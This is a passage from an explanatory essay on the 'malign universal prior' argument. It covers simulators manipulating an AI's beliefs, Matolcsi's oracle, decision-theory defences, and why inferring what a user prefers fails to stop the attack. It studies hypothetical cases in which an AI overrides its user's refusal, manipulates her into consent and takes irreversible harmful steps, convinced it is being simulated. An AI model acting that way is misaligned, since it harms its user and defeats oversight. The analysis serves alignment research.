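Some of the conditions may be less demanding than they look. Christiano points out in the same exchange that a civilisation could make the attempt with a probability of 1%, for a penalty of only about 7 bits. Cohen answers that a civilisation with a slight interest in other universes wouldn't normally decide by lottery whether to act on it. Rival attackers might have a better reason to use a lottery. Xu suggests that if a hundred equally powerful civilisations wanted different things, each could act with a probability of 1% and expect a hundredth of the resources. If one of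 their universes had a much shorter program than the others, the civilisation in that universe would dominate without any agreement.

The condition about computing power is harder to assess, because Beta can't calculate the universal prior either. In the comments on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Nostalgebraist says the attack therefore requires a gap between the computing power needed to use a prior and the power needed to manipulate it. Someone replies that such gaps are common, since almost every problem has some algorithms that are far more efficient than others. That is true of ordinary problems but less obvious for one that no algorithm can solve exactly.

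Beta's rivals face the same difficulty, so the attackers may struggle to predict one another. In August 2025 Wyeth announced a paper on reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that let idealised agents reason about each other. Beta couldn't build an exact one. Alpha would also have to reason about Beta, at least roughly, and the argument works best if Alpha's universe is computable and simple.

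Wyeth no longer thinks the argument contains an obvious logical error, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". Wyeth expects that even if the attackers' universe met every condition, the simulation hypothesis wouldn't start far ahead of competing hypotheses and would lose probability over time.

Wyeth also compares the argument to a case for believing in God. According to that case, it is unlikely that you would be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps another thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. The argument continues that you should then work out what He wants, or He may overturn the natural order to punish you. Wyeth's first reaction was that this is a bad argument and that the universal prior would give it little weight because it is needlessly complicated.

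Wyeth now thinks the universal prior would give it more weight than people do. We know that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it, so we aren't surprised when a reasoner is a person or a robot and not a dust cloud. The universal prior doesn't include that knowledge. To a Cartesian Alpha, it looks like a coincidence that its observations come from a robot's camera, and Beta would explain this. An Alpha that expected from the start to be a physical object in the world would have much less to explain.

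## Would a realistic AI reason this way?

No machine can compute the universal prior, and brute force wouldn't get close. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe tested a new program every 5 × 10^−44 seconds (about the shortest meaningful interval in current physics) for 10^110 years, together they would test about 10^241 programs, roughly the number of possible 800-bit programs. A real AI has to find its hypotheses another way.

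Charlie Steiner's post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal* (2022) helps show how much the universal prior differs from a real machine. Someone who takes in 10^7 bits per second for 80 years gathers about 10^16 bits of experience. A program that listed the state of every electron on Earth would need about 10^51 bits, far more than the experience it was supposed to explain. A program that simulates the whole universe from its beginning is much shorter. Steiner had expected the prior to be fairly harmless because there seemed to be too few simple universes to manipulate so many complicated ones. His estimates changed his mind, though he still thinks the problem is minor. The programs he compares would have to simulate billions of years before they predicted anything, so no AI could use one to choose its next action.

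If the attack threatens real AIs, then, it has to work on an AI that makes educated guesses about other universes without simulating them.

### Kosoy's three conditions

Kosoy thinks the attack works on a realistic AI, and that the oddities of the universal prior are a distraction. She considers an AI vulnerable if it favors simple explanations, is a Cartesian agent, and can reason well enough to do metacosmology, as the Holy One did in her fable.

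Every capable AI needs the bias towards simplicity. Countless rules fit any finite set of observations, and an AI that gave them all equal weight could not predict the next one. Kosoy therefore expects the attack to apply to neural networks too. A Cartesian agent is vulnerable because its hypotheses need bridge rules, which are the reason Beta's simulation is the shorter hypothesis. Kosoy also warns against relying on an AI being too weak for metacosmology, since a design that is safe only for that reason stops being safe when somebody improves it.

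Some critics answer that a sensible AI would use a speed prior, which penalises programs for being slow as well as for being long. In one simple version, a program's weight is 2^−ℓ divided by the number of steps it takes. A program that takes a million times as many steps as another is therefore penalised by about 20 more bits, and simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous number of steps. But a program that simulates the complete physics of our own universe is also slow. A commenter beneath *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that a limit on running time will usually rule out the true hypothesis in that form. An AI with a speed prior would have to describe Earth using shortcuts.

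It could also use shortcuts to think about Beta. Kosoy answers the worry about speed by saying that Alpha doesn't simulate Beta but reasons about what civilisations like Beta's would do, much as an economist can predict that a shortage will raise prices without simulating any shoppers. Such reasoning may take very few steps.

Christiano objected that this would still be a poor use of a computer. If Alpha gets its best predictions by working out what some cleverer being would think, it would do better to learn that being's methods and apply them directly. Kosoy replied with a hypothetical about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Its value is about 1/137, and nobody knows why. If metacosmology showed that simulators like to simulate universes with exactly that value, it would be rational for Alpha to reason about the simulators. Nobody has such evidence,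 and Kosoy presents her conditions informally, not as a theorem. Christiano thinks the malignness of the universal prior is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

A realistic AI might also not be Cartesian in the way the attack requires. One of the replies to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* describes the victim as an agent with a "big dumb hard-coded module" that estimates where the agent most probably is and then acts on the estimate. An AI that grew out of a language model would probably think about its situation more flexibly, and could reject hypotheses full of manipulators, as people do. Another commenter agrees that the scenario is extreme but sees a common fault behind it, which is that bad starting assumptions can corrupt an AI's plans even when no other universe is involved. For example, a planning program that has learned to overrate positions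 in which it has a lot of money will consider only plans that collect money. It will then behave as if it wanted money for its own sake, although its programmers gave it exactly the right goal.

### Matolcsi's oracle

David Matolcsi argues that the attack doesn't need the universal prior. His post *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with its alien neighbours and asks the oracle how likely its President is to approve of the decision ten years later if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in to the aliens' demands. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the demands are unjust, so the oracle should predict a higher chance of approval for war.

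But the oracle first estimates how many oracles are in its position. Simulating only an oracle and its observations takes little computing power, so a civilisation that cared about such moments could run millions of simulations for every one that really happens. Even if only one civilisation in a thousand ran a million of them, simulated oracles would outnumber real ones by about a thousand to one, so the oracle concludes that it is probably simulated.

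The oracle then asks why anyone would simulate it. A natural reason is that the simulators want to influence real oracles that reason in this way. To work out what the simulators want, it estimates what sorts of civilisation are likely to arise. It finds that the aliens' values are more common than human ones, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. In their simulations, the President will approve of giving in and regret going to war. The oracle reports this as its prediction, and the humans give in.

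A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle doesn't believe the farmer exists, though it agrees that his argument would be good if he did.

The universal prior matters only if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the claim that most are simulated would be meaningless without a rule for how much each one counts. If oracles with shorter descriptions count for more, the result is Christiano's argument, in which one simulation in an easily described place can count as much as millions of others.

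In the comments, Matolcsi calls the basic simulation argument "still pretty strong", but he has low confidence in the step from the oracle being in a simulation to the simulation being run to influence it. If most simulators were historians or people playing games, the oracle would learn much less about what happens after it answers. He also concedes that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

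### Would it believe the argument and act on it?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, told Kosoy that no argument from metacosmology could make him stab his family. He also found it hard to imagine believing any such argument with more than 95% confidence. Even if every step led to the conclusion that he was in a simulation, he would still wonder whether he ought to be thinking about metacosmology.

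Kosoy had compared the case to surgery and to religious belief. Byrnes replied that people who do strange things for religious reasons usually have more direct motives, such as thinking they hear God's voice or wanting to fit in. Kosoy thought Byrnes's doubts came from not actually knowing any metacosmology, and that he would feel differently if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

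Beta may not need a probability near 95%, since a promise of 1,000,000 against a loss of 10,000 lowered Alpha's threshold to about 1%. Doubts like Byrnes's would protect the user only if they pushed the probability below that threshold or made Alpha reluctant to act on arguments it only half believed.

Byrnes then asked Kosoy whether she, as an intelligent reasoner, would believe the attackers' story if she thought about it for long enough, and if not, why an AI would. Kosoy answered that the argument depends on who is considering it. The Holy One has good reason to think that somebody is simulating her because her decisions matter, while a milkmaid has much less reason because attackers gain nothing from targeting milkmaids. So people finding the argument unconvincing is weak evidence about what a powerful AI would think.

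He also asked why an AI couldn't resist the attack by inventing a theory of its own place in the world, or by simply reading Kosoy's. Kosoy thinks a Cartesian agent could learn to reason as a physical part of the world. But she suspects it would do this by adopting a hypothesis that was itself an agent with different goals, which might be just as dangerous.

Matolcsi accepts much of the argument but carries on as before. He reasons that people on Earth spend very little time thinking about simulations, but that simulators would find those moments unusually interesting. While writing his post alone in a small room, he therefore thought he was probably in a small simulation of just himself, though he would put the chance below 50% if he were on a beach. He thought there was a decent chance that a message of thanks would appear in the sky when he finished, yet he says he would have turned down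 a $100 bet that it would. Money is worthless in a simulation that is about to end, so he makes his decisions as if he were in the real world. An assistant that cares only about one woman's life couldn't discount the simulation so easily.

Training might give an AI some of the same common sense. Real people refuse Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and promises an infinite reward in return. A commenter on Matolcsi's post predicts that companies will train their AIs to refuse such offers long before any AI is superhuman, because users could otherwise talk them into anything. Matolcsi agrees that training wouldn't produce an oracle like his. But an acausal attack involves no stranger and works through the AI's own reasoning, which the AI could still trust after learning to distrust strangers' promises.

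### Can a limited reasoner predict its simulators?

Alpha and Beta have to predict each other. Nostalgebraist's objection about computing power is hardest to answer if they both do this by simulation. Beta's simulation of Alpha's world would have to include Alpha's reasoning about Beta, which would include a slower simulation of Beta's world, and so on. Beta's simulation would reach the decision Beta wanted to influence only after the chance to influence it had passed.

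Nostalgebraist adds that practical reasoners need fast methods, which would give little weight to a slow program containing Beta's whole universe. Beta could then predict the methods people use but not influence them. It could influence the universal prior, but nobody uses that, and Beta can't predict it.

One reply compares Beta to one of ten experts whom a government has asked for advice. She can guess which signals the government will trust and where the other nine are weak, and present herself accordingly. She doesn't need to build a second government and hire copies of the ten experts to do this. A sceptic points out that the other nine can do the same. The expert's defender replies that this makes it a game, which the best player will win.

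Another commenter imagines giving several people different facts about a pyramid, such as its height or the areas of its faces, and asking each person for the pyramid's volume. A good geometer who knew which kinds of fact each person had could work out who would be able to answer, without imagining anyone's thoughts. Perhaps Alpha and Beta can predict each other in the same way, by working out what any competent reasoner would do in the other's position.

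Nostalgebraist doubts that rough predictions are good enough. Alpha's rough model of Beta would contain an even rougher model of Alpha, and small errors at each level might add up to a completely different answer. Similarly, an engineer who ignores the very thin layer of air next to a wing's surface, which behaves differently from the rest, gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The defender replies that a chess program can't model each player's reasoning about the other indefinitely either. Some programs simulate random moves for both players after a certain point and still play well.

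There is no mathematical answer to this yet. Suppose Beta could see a prediction of its own message and always sent the opposite. The only prediction that could be correct would be 50/50, so the message would carry no information. One commenter suspects that most attempts to send a message through a prior would end like this. Another answers that if 2^100 messages were possible and only two were consistent with the prediction, the message would still convey 99 bits. Both agree that they would need a proper model of the situation to get any further.

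The economist's kind of reasoning is the most plausible for a real AI, but it yields only general conclusions. Alpha might infer that many civilisations run simulations, but not what any of those civilisations would reward.

### What would the simulators want?

A commenter on Matolcsi's post sees no way for the oracle to find out which side its simulators are on and argues that, without evidence, either side is equally likely. The simulators might even be humans who won the war and are now trying to win back the oracle. Others object that more computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so the oracle can't infer anything about what the simulators ultimately want just from the fact that they run simulations.

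Matolcsi replies that nearly all simulators, whatever their goals, have at least one interest in common. They would like humanity to hand over power to an AI that works out what possible simulators want and serves those wishes. He also expects a superintelligence with a lot of computing power to learn at least something about the simulators' values, perhaps by running simulations of its own. Wyeth similarly concedes that even if attackers in different universes fail to coordinate, their values may have enough in common that they push in the same direction.

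How much Alpha needs to know depends on how sure it is that it is in a simulation. Let *p* be the probability that it is, and suppose that a share *q* of the simulators would reward a plan with a gain of *G*, while the rest would give the same reward for doing nothing. If the plan would cost the user *L* on Earth, Alpha prefers it when

*p*(2*q* − 1)*G* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

With *G* = 1,000,000 and *L* = 10,000 again, if *p* is 2%, Alpha has to think that about 75% of the simulators favour the plan before it carries the plan out. If *p* is 50%, 50.5% is enough, and if *p* is 99%, 50.006% is enough. Ignorance of the simulators' values therefore protects the user fairly well while Alpha considers the simulation unlikely, but hardly at all once Alpha is convinced. By then, even very slight evidence about what the simulators want could decide whether Alpha carries out the plan, and Matolcsi's common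 interest would be considerably stronger evidence than that.

### Refusing to be influenced

Alpha might escape by being the sort of agent that never gives in. Running simulations takes resources, which is worthwhile for Beta only if an Alpha on Earth does what Beta wants. If Beta predicts that Alpha will refuse, it has no reason to run the simulations, so Alpha isn't in one and loses nothing by refusing. If Beta predicts that Alpha will comply, it does have a reason to run them, so Alpha is right to think that it may be in one, and complying makes sense too.

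A commenter on Wyeth's post defends this reply and suspects that malign priors are much more a problem of decision theory than of belief. The reply relies on the "logical" kind of decision theory mentioned earlier.

His opponent asks how Alpha knows that refusing will deter Beta. Alpha must believe that Beta can predict it, that Beta wants only influence, and that Beta gives up when influence is impossible. These beliefs all come from Alpha's prior, so they may be wrong in a way that helps an attacker. Under another malign hypothesis, Beta runs the simulations anyway and punishes every refusal. Alpha might not recognise this hypothesis as an attack. It might just predict that nearly everything it could do will end in disaster, which would feel like any other belief about the world. If Alpha concluded that its beliefs were being used against it, that conclusion would also be a belief and could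 be wrong in the same way.

The defender answered that Alpha can compare imagined cases, and that in a case where Alpha ignores the simulation, Beta has no motive to create it, so the simulation's probability is zero. The opponent couldn't see what it would mean for Alpha to ignore its own predictions, since it has nothing else to base a decision on. Nobody has yet worked out a precise theory of such imagined cases, and the two didn't resolve their disagreement. The opponent has the stronger argument on whether the defence is complete, because a rule for refusing attackers works only when Alpha can tell that it faces one.

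An AI that follows causal decision theory, an older approach, seems safer because it considers only what its action will cause and so has no interest in bargaining with agents it can't affect, but those agents can still influence it acausally through its beliefs. Wyeth argues that such an AI serves only the universe it believes it is in, and that experience should correct it if it is wrong about which universe that is. A commenter calls the general idea "an enormous misconception". Suppose the AI works out that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations where the simulators reward obedience. It then obeys because it thinks that obeying will very probably *cause* the reward. Wyeth questions the 99.9%, because running more simulations doesn't necessarily make them more probable.

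The same commenter doesn't expect this to happen to a real superintelligence. The first ones will probably reason with rules of thumb, as humans do, and will ignore the attack for the same reasons humans do. Later ones might adopt an exact decision theory, but only after thinking about problems like this one for much longer than any human has.

Nostalgebraist suggests that attackers might have no reason to start. If Alpha and Beta both live in universes that programs can describe, both are trying to work out where they are, and both could fall for the same trick. A civilisation that chose to manipulate others would in effect be choosing to be manipulated by civilisations like it. Everyone would be better off if no one did it, and agents who understood this could trust their priors. The difficulty is that some agents might not understand it. Beta could attack a naive AI without fearing that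 the AI would do the same to Beta, and the first powerful AI that a civilisation builds might well be naive.

Christiano favours a different use of decision theory, in which Alpha could start from what it values and choose the action that would do the most good across all the universes it cares about, without first asking which of them it is probably observing. He thinks malign hypotheses might account for most of the probability of Alpha's experiences but very little of what it considers valuable. But he adds that an AI would be vulnerable again if it had to work out its values from those same experiences, for example by learning what a particular human wants.

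## Why does asking what the user would prefer not stop the attack?

Rohin Shah objected to Kosoy's example on the grounds that the user would never knowingly let Alpha release factories that ruin her country. Alpha knows her well, so it should be able to predict that she would forbid the plan, and an AI that wants to serve her should then drop it. If this objection held, nobody would have to settle what Alpha should believe about other universes. Shah and Kosoy debated it over several rounds.

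### Predicting a refusal

Shah objected that Alpha isn't corrigible if it can predict the user's refusal and takes the irreversible step anyway. A corrigible AI lets its user correct it, stop it and stay informed. Shah added that it would be hard to argue that such an Alpha was trying to do what the user wanted. This rules out the attack on any AI that predicts a refusal and respects it, but leaves open whether Alpha would predict one.

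Kosoy answered that Alpha might predict that the user would approve, because in Beta's simulation she would confirm the step. Alpha averages its forecast of her answer over the worlds it might be in, weighted by their probability. Suppose Alpha is 98% sure that it is in the simulation, and thinks the chance of a yes is 95% there and 2% on Earth. Its overall forecast of a yes is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 93%. Alpha can therefore expect approval even if it understands the real user perfectly, because it doubts that she is the one who will answer.

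The attack defeats a safeguard that consults only Alpha's prediction of the user's answer, but not one that actually asks the user. If the simulated user agrees where the real one would refuse, the simulation no longer matches Earth, so a real "no" would be strong evidence against that version of the hypothesis. But Alpha has less reason to ask if it is fairly sure of the answer, and Beta could further discourage asking by rewarding Alpha only if it acts at once.

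Kosoy also suggested that the real user might say yes because Alpha had manipulated her, after the simulation hypothesis disabled whatever defences the designers had built against manipulation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) suggests defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where they choose very badly by the standard of their own wishes. If Alpha applied this test while believing in Beta's simulation, it would conclude that it was not manipulating her. It would expect a yes to bring her free power and good health, so talking her into it would look like good advice. Her yes is therefore weak evidence that the plan is safe if Alpha was able to talk to her first.

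Kosoy favours designs with a mathematical limit on regret, which is how much worse the AI does than the best policy it could have followed had it known its environment. Shah next guessed that such a design would hold Alpha back as long as the user didn't believe in Beta's simulation. But Shah argued that Alpha would then have to know that she didn't believe in it, and if it knew that, it could surely predict that she would refuse.

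This is a good reply to the forecast of 93%. If the simulated user is as sceptical as the real one, Alpha should expect a no in both worlds. Shah also pointed out that any assumption that protects Kosoy's design could protect an AI that merely tries to help. Kosoy agreed, but said that the protection would then come entirely from the assumptions in the prior and not from the AI's good intentions.

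Shah's argument still has a gap, because Alpha may correctly predict that the user would refuse but regard her refusal as a mistake. Christiano has said that by what a user "wants" he means something more idealised than her current opinion, and that an assistant lets her down if it doesn't mention a consideration that would completely change her mind. If true, "We are in a simulation, and you will be far better off if I do this" would be such a consideration. An Alpha that serves her idealised wishes could therefore overrule her in good faith. A corrigible Alpha would stop because she said no, whatever it thought she really wanted.

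### Why Alpha and its user disagree

It may seem odd that Alpha could expect to overrule a user who has seen the same evidence. If she is intelligent and Alpha can explain its reasoning, one of them should persuade the other.

The argument that one is in a simulation depends on who is considering it, as Kosoy said of the Holy One and the milkmaid. Even if both came to believe they were simulated, they might believe in different simulators, since someone simulating a milkmaid would probably want something different from someone simulating the Holy One.

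Alpha and the user can disagree widely about how likely they are to be simulated. As an invented example, suppose that there are 99 simulated Alphas for every real one, and that Alpha thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 100. It then thinks it is simulated with a probability of 99%. Beta only has to reproduce what Alpha can observe of the user, so in most simulations it generates her typed words without simulating her mind. Suppose that Beta simulates a whole person, including experiences such as headaches, in one simulation out of a thousand. There are then 0.099 simulated users for every real one, and a user who notices that she has a headache should think she is simulated with a probability of 0.099/1.099, or 9%.

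Now suppose the plan would gain her 1,000 in the simulation and lose her 10,000 on Earth. It is worth carrying out if the probability of the simulation is above 10,000/11,000 (about 91%). Alpha favours it and she opposes it, although they agree about how many simulations there are and both want her life to go well.

The user can't pass her evidence on to Alpha. If she types that she is real and has a headache, Alpha will reason that the simulated user would type the same thing. Matolcsi's oracle treated the farmer's protest the same way. Kosoy suspects that agents that reason as physical parts of the world would have to converge on the same beliefs, but hasn't proved it.

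### How an AI infers what someone wants

So far we have assumed that Alpha knows what its user values and is wrong only about the world. A real assistant has to infer her values from what she does, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the machine looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the machine observes the policy and infers the reward function.

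An assistant can't infer a user's preferences from her actions without a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's actions depend on their wishes. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the action's long-run value to the person and *β* measures how reliably she chooses well. If *β* is 1 and she is choosing between two actions worth 2 and 1, she picks the better one about 73% of the time. The assistant that booked a train to Edinburgh used a behavioural model when it estimated how often each kind of traveller buys an express ticket.

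Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in this approach as a way to build helpful machines. A robot that copied the reward function of a person who wants coffee would want coffee itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches is a poor teacher, since she never shows it where the spare beans are. They proposed a game, now often called an assistance game, with these parts:

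- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each of the two players, a human and a robot;
- a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a hidden parameter *θ*, which describes what the human wants and which only she observes;
- a reward *R*, which depends on the state, both actions and *θ*, and which both players receive;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and *θ*, which both players know, and a discount factor for later rewards.

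The robot's reward is the same as the human's, but the robot doesn't know what that reward is, so both gain when she teaches it what she values. In one example, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that *θ* is 0.51 and that the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If she works as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02 to her. The robot concludes that *θ* is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, averages this to 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot understands that she likes both about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

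Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play as well as possible while basing its choices only on the current state and its belief about *θ*. This makes the game easier to solve, but it also means that an attacker who could shift that belief could redirect everything the robot does.

In the game, *θ* is the only secret. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) drops the assumption that the human acts rationally, but its method still relies on her having full information. Alpha thinks its user doesn't know a crucial fact, that she lives in a simulation. It will therefore take her refusal as evidence of what she would want if the world were Earth, not of what would be good for her in the simulation it believes she lives in.

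### Different wishes, same behaviour

Suppose that Alpha shows its user pairs of factory designs. The design with an off switch always comes first on the list, and she always picks it. At least four accounts of her fit this:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| An off switch | She picks what she prefers | Keep the switch |
| No off switch | She always picks what she likes least | Remove the switch |
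| Neither in particular | She picks whatever comes first | Either design |
| The results of having no switch | She wrongly thinks those results would be terrible | Remove the switch |

Each account predicts all her choices with certainty, so watching her make a thousand more would not change their relative probabilities. Alpha could rule out the third account by changing the order of the list, but someone could then propose a more complicated habit that also fits the new choices.

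Armstrong and Mindermann turned this into a theorem. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is her reward function and *p* is her planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. They assume that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. An AI that assumes nothing about her planner also has no safe choice, because whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

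Preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy, fails here. If a planner and reward (*p*, *R*) fit the user's behaviour, so does the pair in which she wants the exact opposite and plans in exactly the opposite way, and the two minus signs add only a little code. I would worry less about this pair than about the others that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because even ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely than the original. Some absurd pairs are probably *shorter* than the sensible one. For example, she might want nothing and just behave as she does, or she might want, at each moment, precisely the action she takes. A sensible account has to include facts about her irrationality, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible account is longer,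 and they call this a conjecture.

People can work out what their friends want, and they mostly agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable wish or an ordinary mistake, and that an AI would need those assumptions too. It couldn't infer them from behaviour alone.

### How much doubt remains under better models

Later work examines what an AI could learn under stronger assumptions about people. Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. For example, a reward function could give the user a bonus whenever she enters the kitchen and take it back, adjusted for the delay, when she leaves. This would give her no reason to act differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that, under one standard model, the user's behaviour determines her rewards except for adjustments of this kind, provided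 that her discount rate and how her actions affect the world are known.

The AI can go wrong when it applies what it has learned to a world that works differently. Suppose a button leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B half the time, and the user is indifferent between pressing it and not. A and B might both be worth 0 to her, or A might be worth 1,000,000 and B −1,000,000, or the reverse. The AI can learn only the average of the two values from her behaviour. If a new button leads to A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time, pressing it is worth 0, 20,000 or −20,000, depending on which of these is right.

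*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this for the three most common behavioural models. If the behavioural model is correct and the world stays the same, the AI learns enough to act well. But if the rules that determine how actions lead to outcomes change at all, even in a single state, reward functions that fitted the user's behaviour equally well can disagree as much as any two reward functions can. The same can happen if the AI slightly misunderstood the world the user was acting in when it learned from her.

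The rules of Beta's simulated world change at the departure, and an Alpha that believes in the simulation may misread how its user's actions on Earth relate to their results. Both theorems therefore apply, but they describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate point out that their standard is strict, and an assistant that knew people were unlikely to value any outcome at a million would do better in practice.

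Beliefs add a further difficulty, because a person acts on what she expects to happen. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains a person's behaviour by her rewards, her beliefs about the consequences of each action, and how much she discounts the future. Without further restrictions, different combinations of the three produce the same behaviour. An observer who already knows the rewards can sometimes infer the beliefs, as when a player serving in a game only wants to win. But nobody can give Alpha a list of its user's rewards, so her refusal to remove the off switch could come from what she values or from what she expects, which is the difference between the first and last rows of the table.

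An AI may know what a person would choose without knowing how strongly she prefers it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what she wants, and whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can find out only which action she prefers in each state. Alpha also needs to know how strong her preferences are, because its decision depends on the ratio of the loss on Earth to the promised gain.

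People who are forced to choose can appear to have preferences they don't have. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a person who can't rank two options but has to choose may fall back on a secondary rule, often with a random element. An AI may also mistake a means for an end. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared short clips of play, and a program learned a reward function from their choices. An AI trained on that reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, presumably because people had preferred clips in which it was getting closer to the key.

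Today's chatbots learn from such comparisons, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that these only partly determine the reward and give little information about cases people haven't compared. For example, no user has compared two answers about what should happen after the laws of nature change.

A language model knows a great deal about people in general, which narrows the possibilities far more than these theorems require. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone cared about it. She now thinks a model would know, but she worries that developers have no reliable way to make it aim for what it knows people care about, and instead train it on a reward inferred from people's feedback. Keeping the AI uncertain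 about the reward helps with accidental patterns in the feedback, but she warns that if the feedback is systematically biased, the AI will still infer the wrong reward.

### A false user in a false world

Alpha's hypotheses have to cover the user as well as the world, and her past behaviour fits many combinations of the two, which gives Beta more ways to attack. In Kosoy's original example, Beta has to offer something the real user would love. If the hypothesis can also include false preferences, Beta could simulate a user who behaves just like the real one but would be delighted by whatever the factories make, so Beta wouldn't have to provide free power or cure anyone.

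General doubt about the user's wishes isn't enough for this, because the possibility that she loves the factories' output and the possibility that she hates it cancel out, as the rival offers from Beta and Gamma did. But the simulation hypothesis could make one kind of user more likely than the other, since Beta decides what the simulated user is like, and Alpha may be able to guess which kind would suit Beta.

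False preferences also make the hypothesis harder to refute by asking. Suppose Alpha assigns a probability of 2% to being on Earth, 49% to being in a simulation where its user would agree, and 49% to being in a simulation where she would refuse because she doesn't know what is good for her. It expects a refusal with probabilities of 98%, 5% and 98%, respectively. Alpha asks, and she refuses. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities become about 4% for Earth, 5% for the first simulation and 92% for the second, so Alpha is still 96% sure that it is in a simulation. If it treats her answer only as evidence about her wishes, it may go ahead anyway, so her refusal protects her only if Alpha obeys it even when it thinks she is wrong.

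The hypothesis could even replace the user, as in the attack on the Holy One's loyalties. The woman's refusal would then be just another fact about Alpha's environment, and Alpha would have no more reason to obey it than to obey a character in a film, unless its designers had tied its idea of the user to a particular physical person.

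## Would experience correct the false belief, or is the failure systematic?

A single refusal from the user left Alpha 96% sure that it was in a simulation. But Alpha might work for her for years and learn from everything that happens. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that once a predictor that uses the universal prior has seen enough data, malign hypotheses lose their influence over it.

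Beta can influence such a predictor only by making it predict something that the true hypothesis wouldn't. If that prediction is wrong, Beta's program loses weight. If Beta always predicts correctly, its program keeps its weight but doesn't change the predictor's answers. Wentworth concluded that Beta can't influence the predictor in the long run, and that the problem must go away if people give the predictor enough data before they ask it for any answers.

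### A budget for mistakes

Wentworth was relying on the limit on the predictor's total loss, which has a short proof. Suppose a 600-bit program prints exactly what Alpha observes on Earth. Because of that program's weight, the predictor assigns Alpha's whole history a probability of at least 2^−600, however long the history becomes. That probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor assigned to each bit as it arrived. The product halves each time the predictor assigns a probability of one half to the next bit in the history. This can happen at most 600 times, because the product can't fall below 2^−600.

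Confident mistakes use up the budget faster. A predictor loses about 10 bits each time it assigns a probability of 0.1% to what happens, so it can make at most 60 such mistakes in total.

In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang proves a similar limit for worlds that involve chance. Here an error is a gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. The expected total of these errors over an endless future is at most the negative logarithm of the true hypothesis's prior probability. The errors still to come therefore shrink towards zero, even if an enemy chose the program behind our world to make prediction as hard as possible.

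The choice of programming language could make Beta's universe look extremely likely at the start, but more data also helps with this problem. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) mentions the response that different versions of the universal prior converge as data accumulates.

But the limit restricts how many mistakes the predictor makes, not when it makes them. It could make all 60 of its confident mistakes in the first week, or make one every century. Wentworth acknowledged that we never know how much data is enough, because the answer depends on a constant that no computer can calculate.

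### When the AI's output changes the world

The guarantee applies only if one of the predictor's hypotheses is true. Wentworth pointed out that this condition can fail when the world depends on the predictor's output. Someone could use a copy of the predictor to find out what the original will predict, then arrange for something else to happen. Random guesses would then do better than the predictor.

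A prediction can also make itself true. Suppose people trust the predictor and ask it whether a bank will fail this week. If it predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either prediction would be accurate, so Beta could choose whichever suited it without losing any weight.

The formal reason is that no program can calculate the universal prior, so no program can reproduce a world containing a machine that uses it. A more limited predictor has a similar problem. A commenter beneath *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggests using only programs up to a certain length and running time, which preserves the limit on the predictor's mistakes relative to the best of these programs. But running all of them takes longer than running any one of them, so none has time to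 simulate the predictor step by step.

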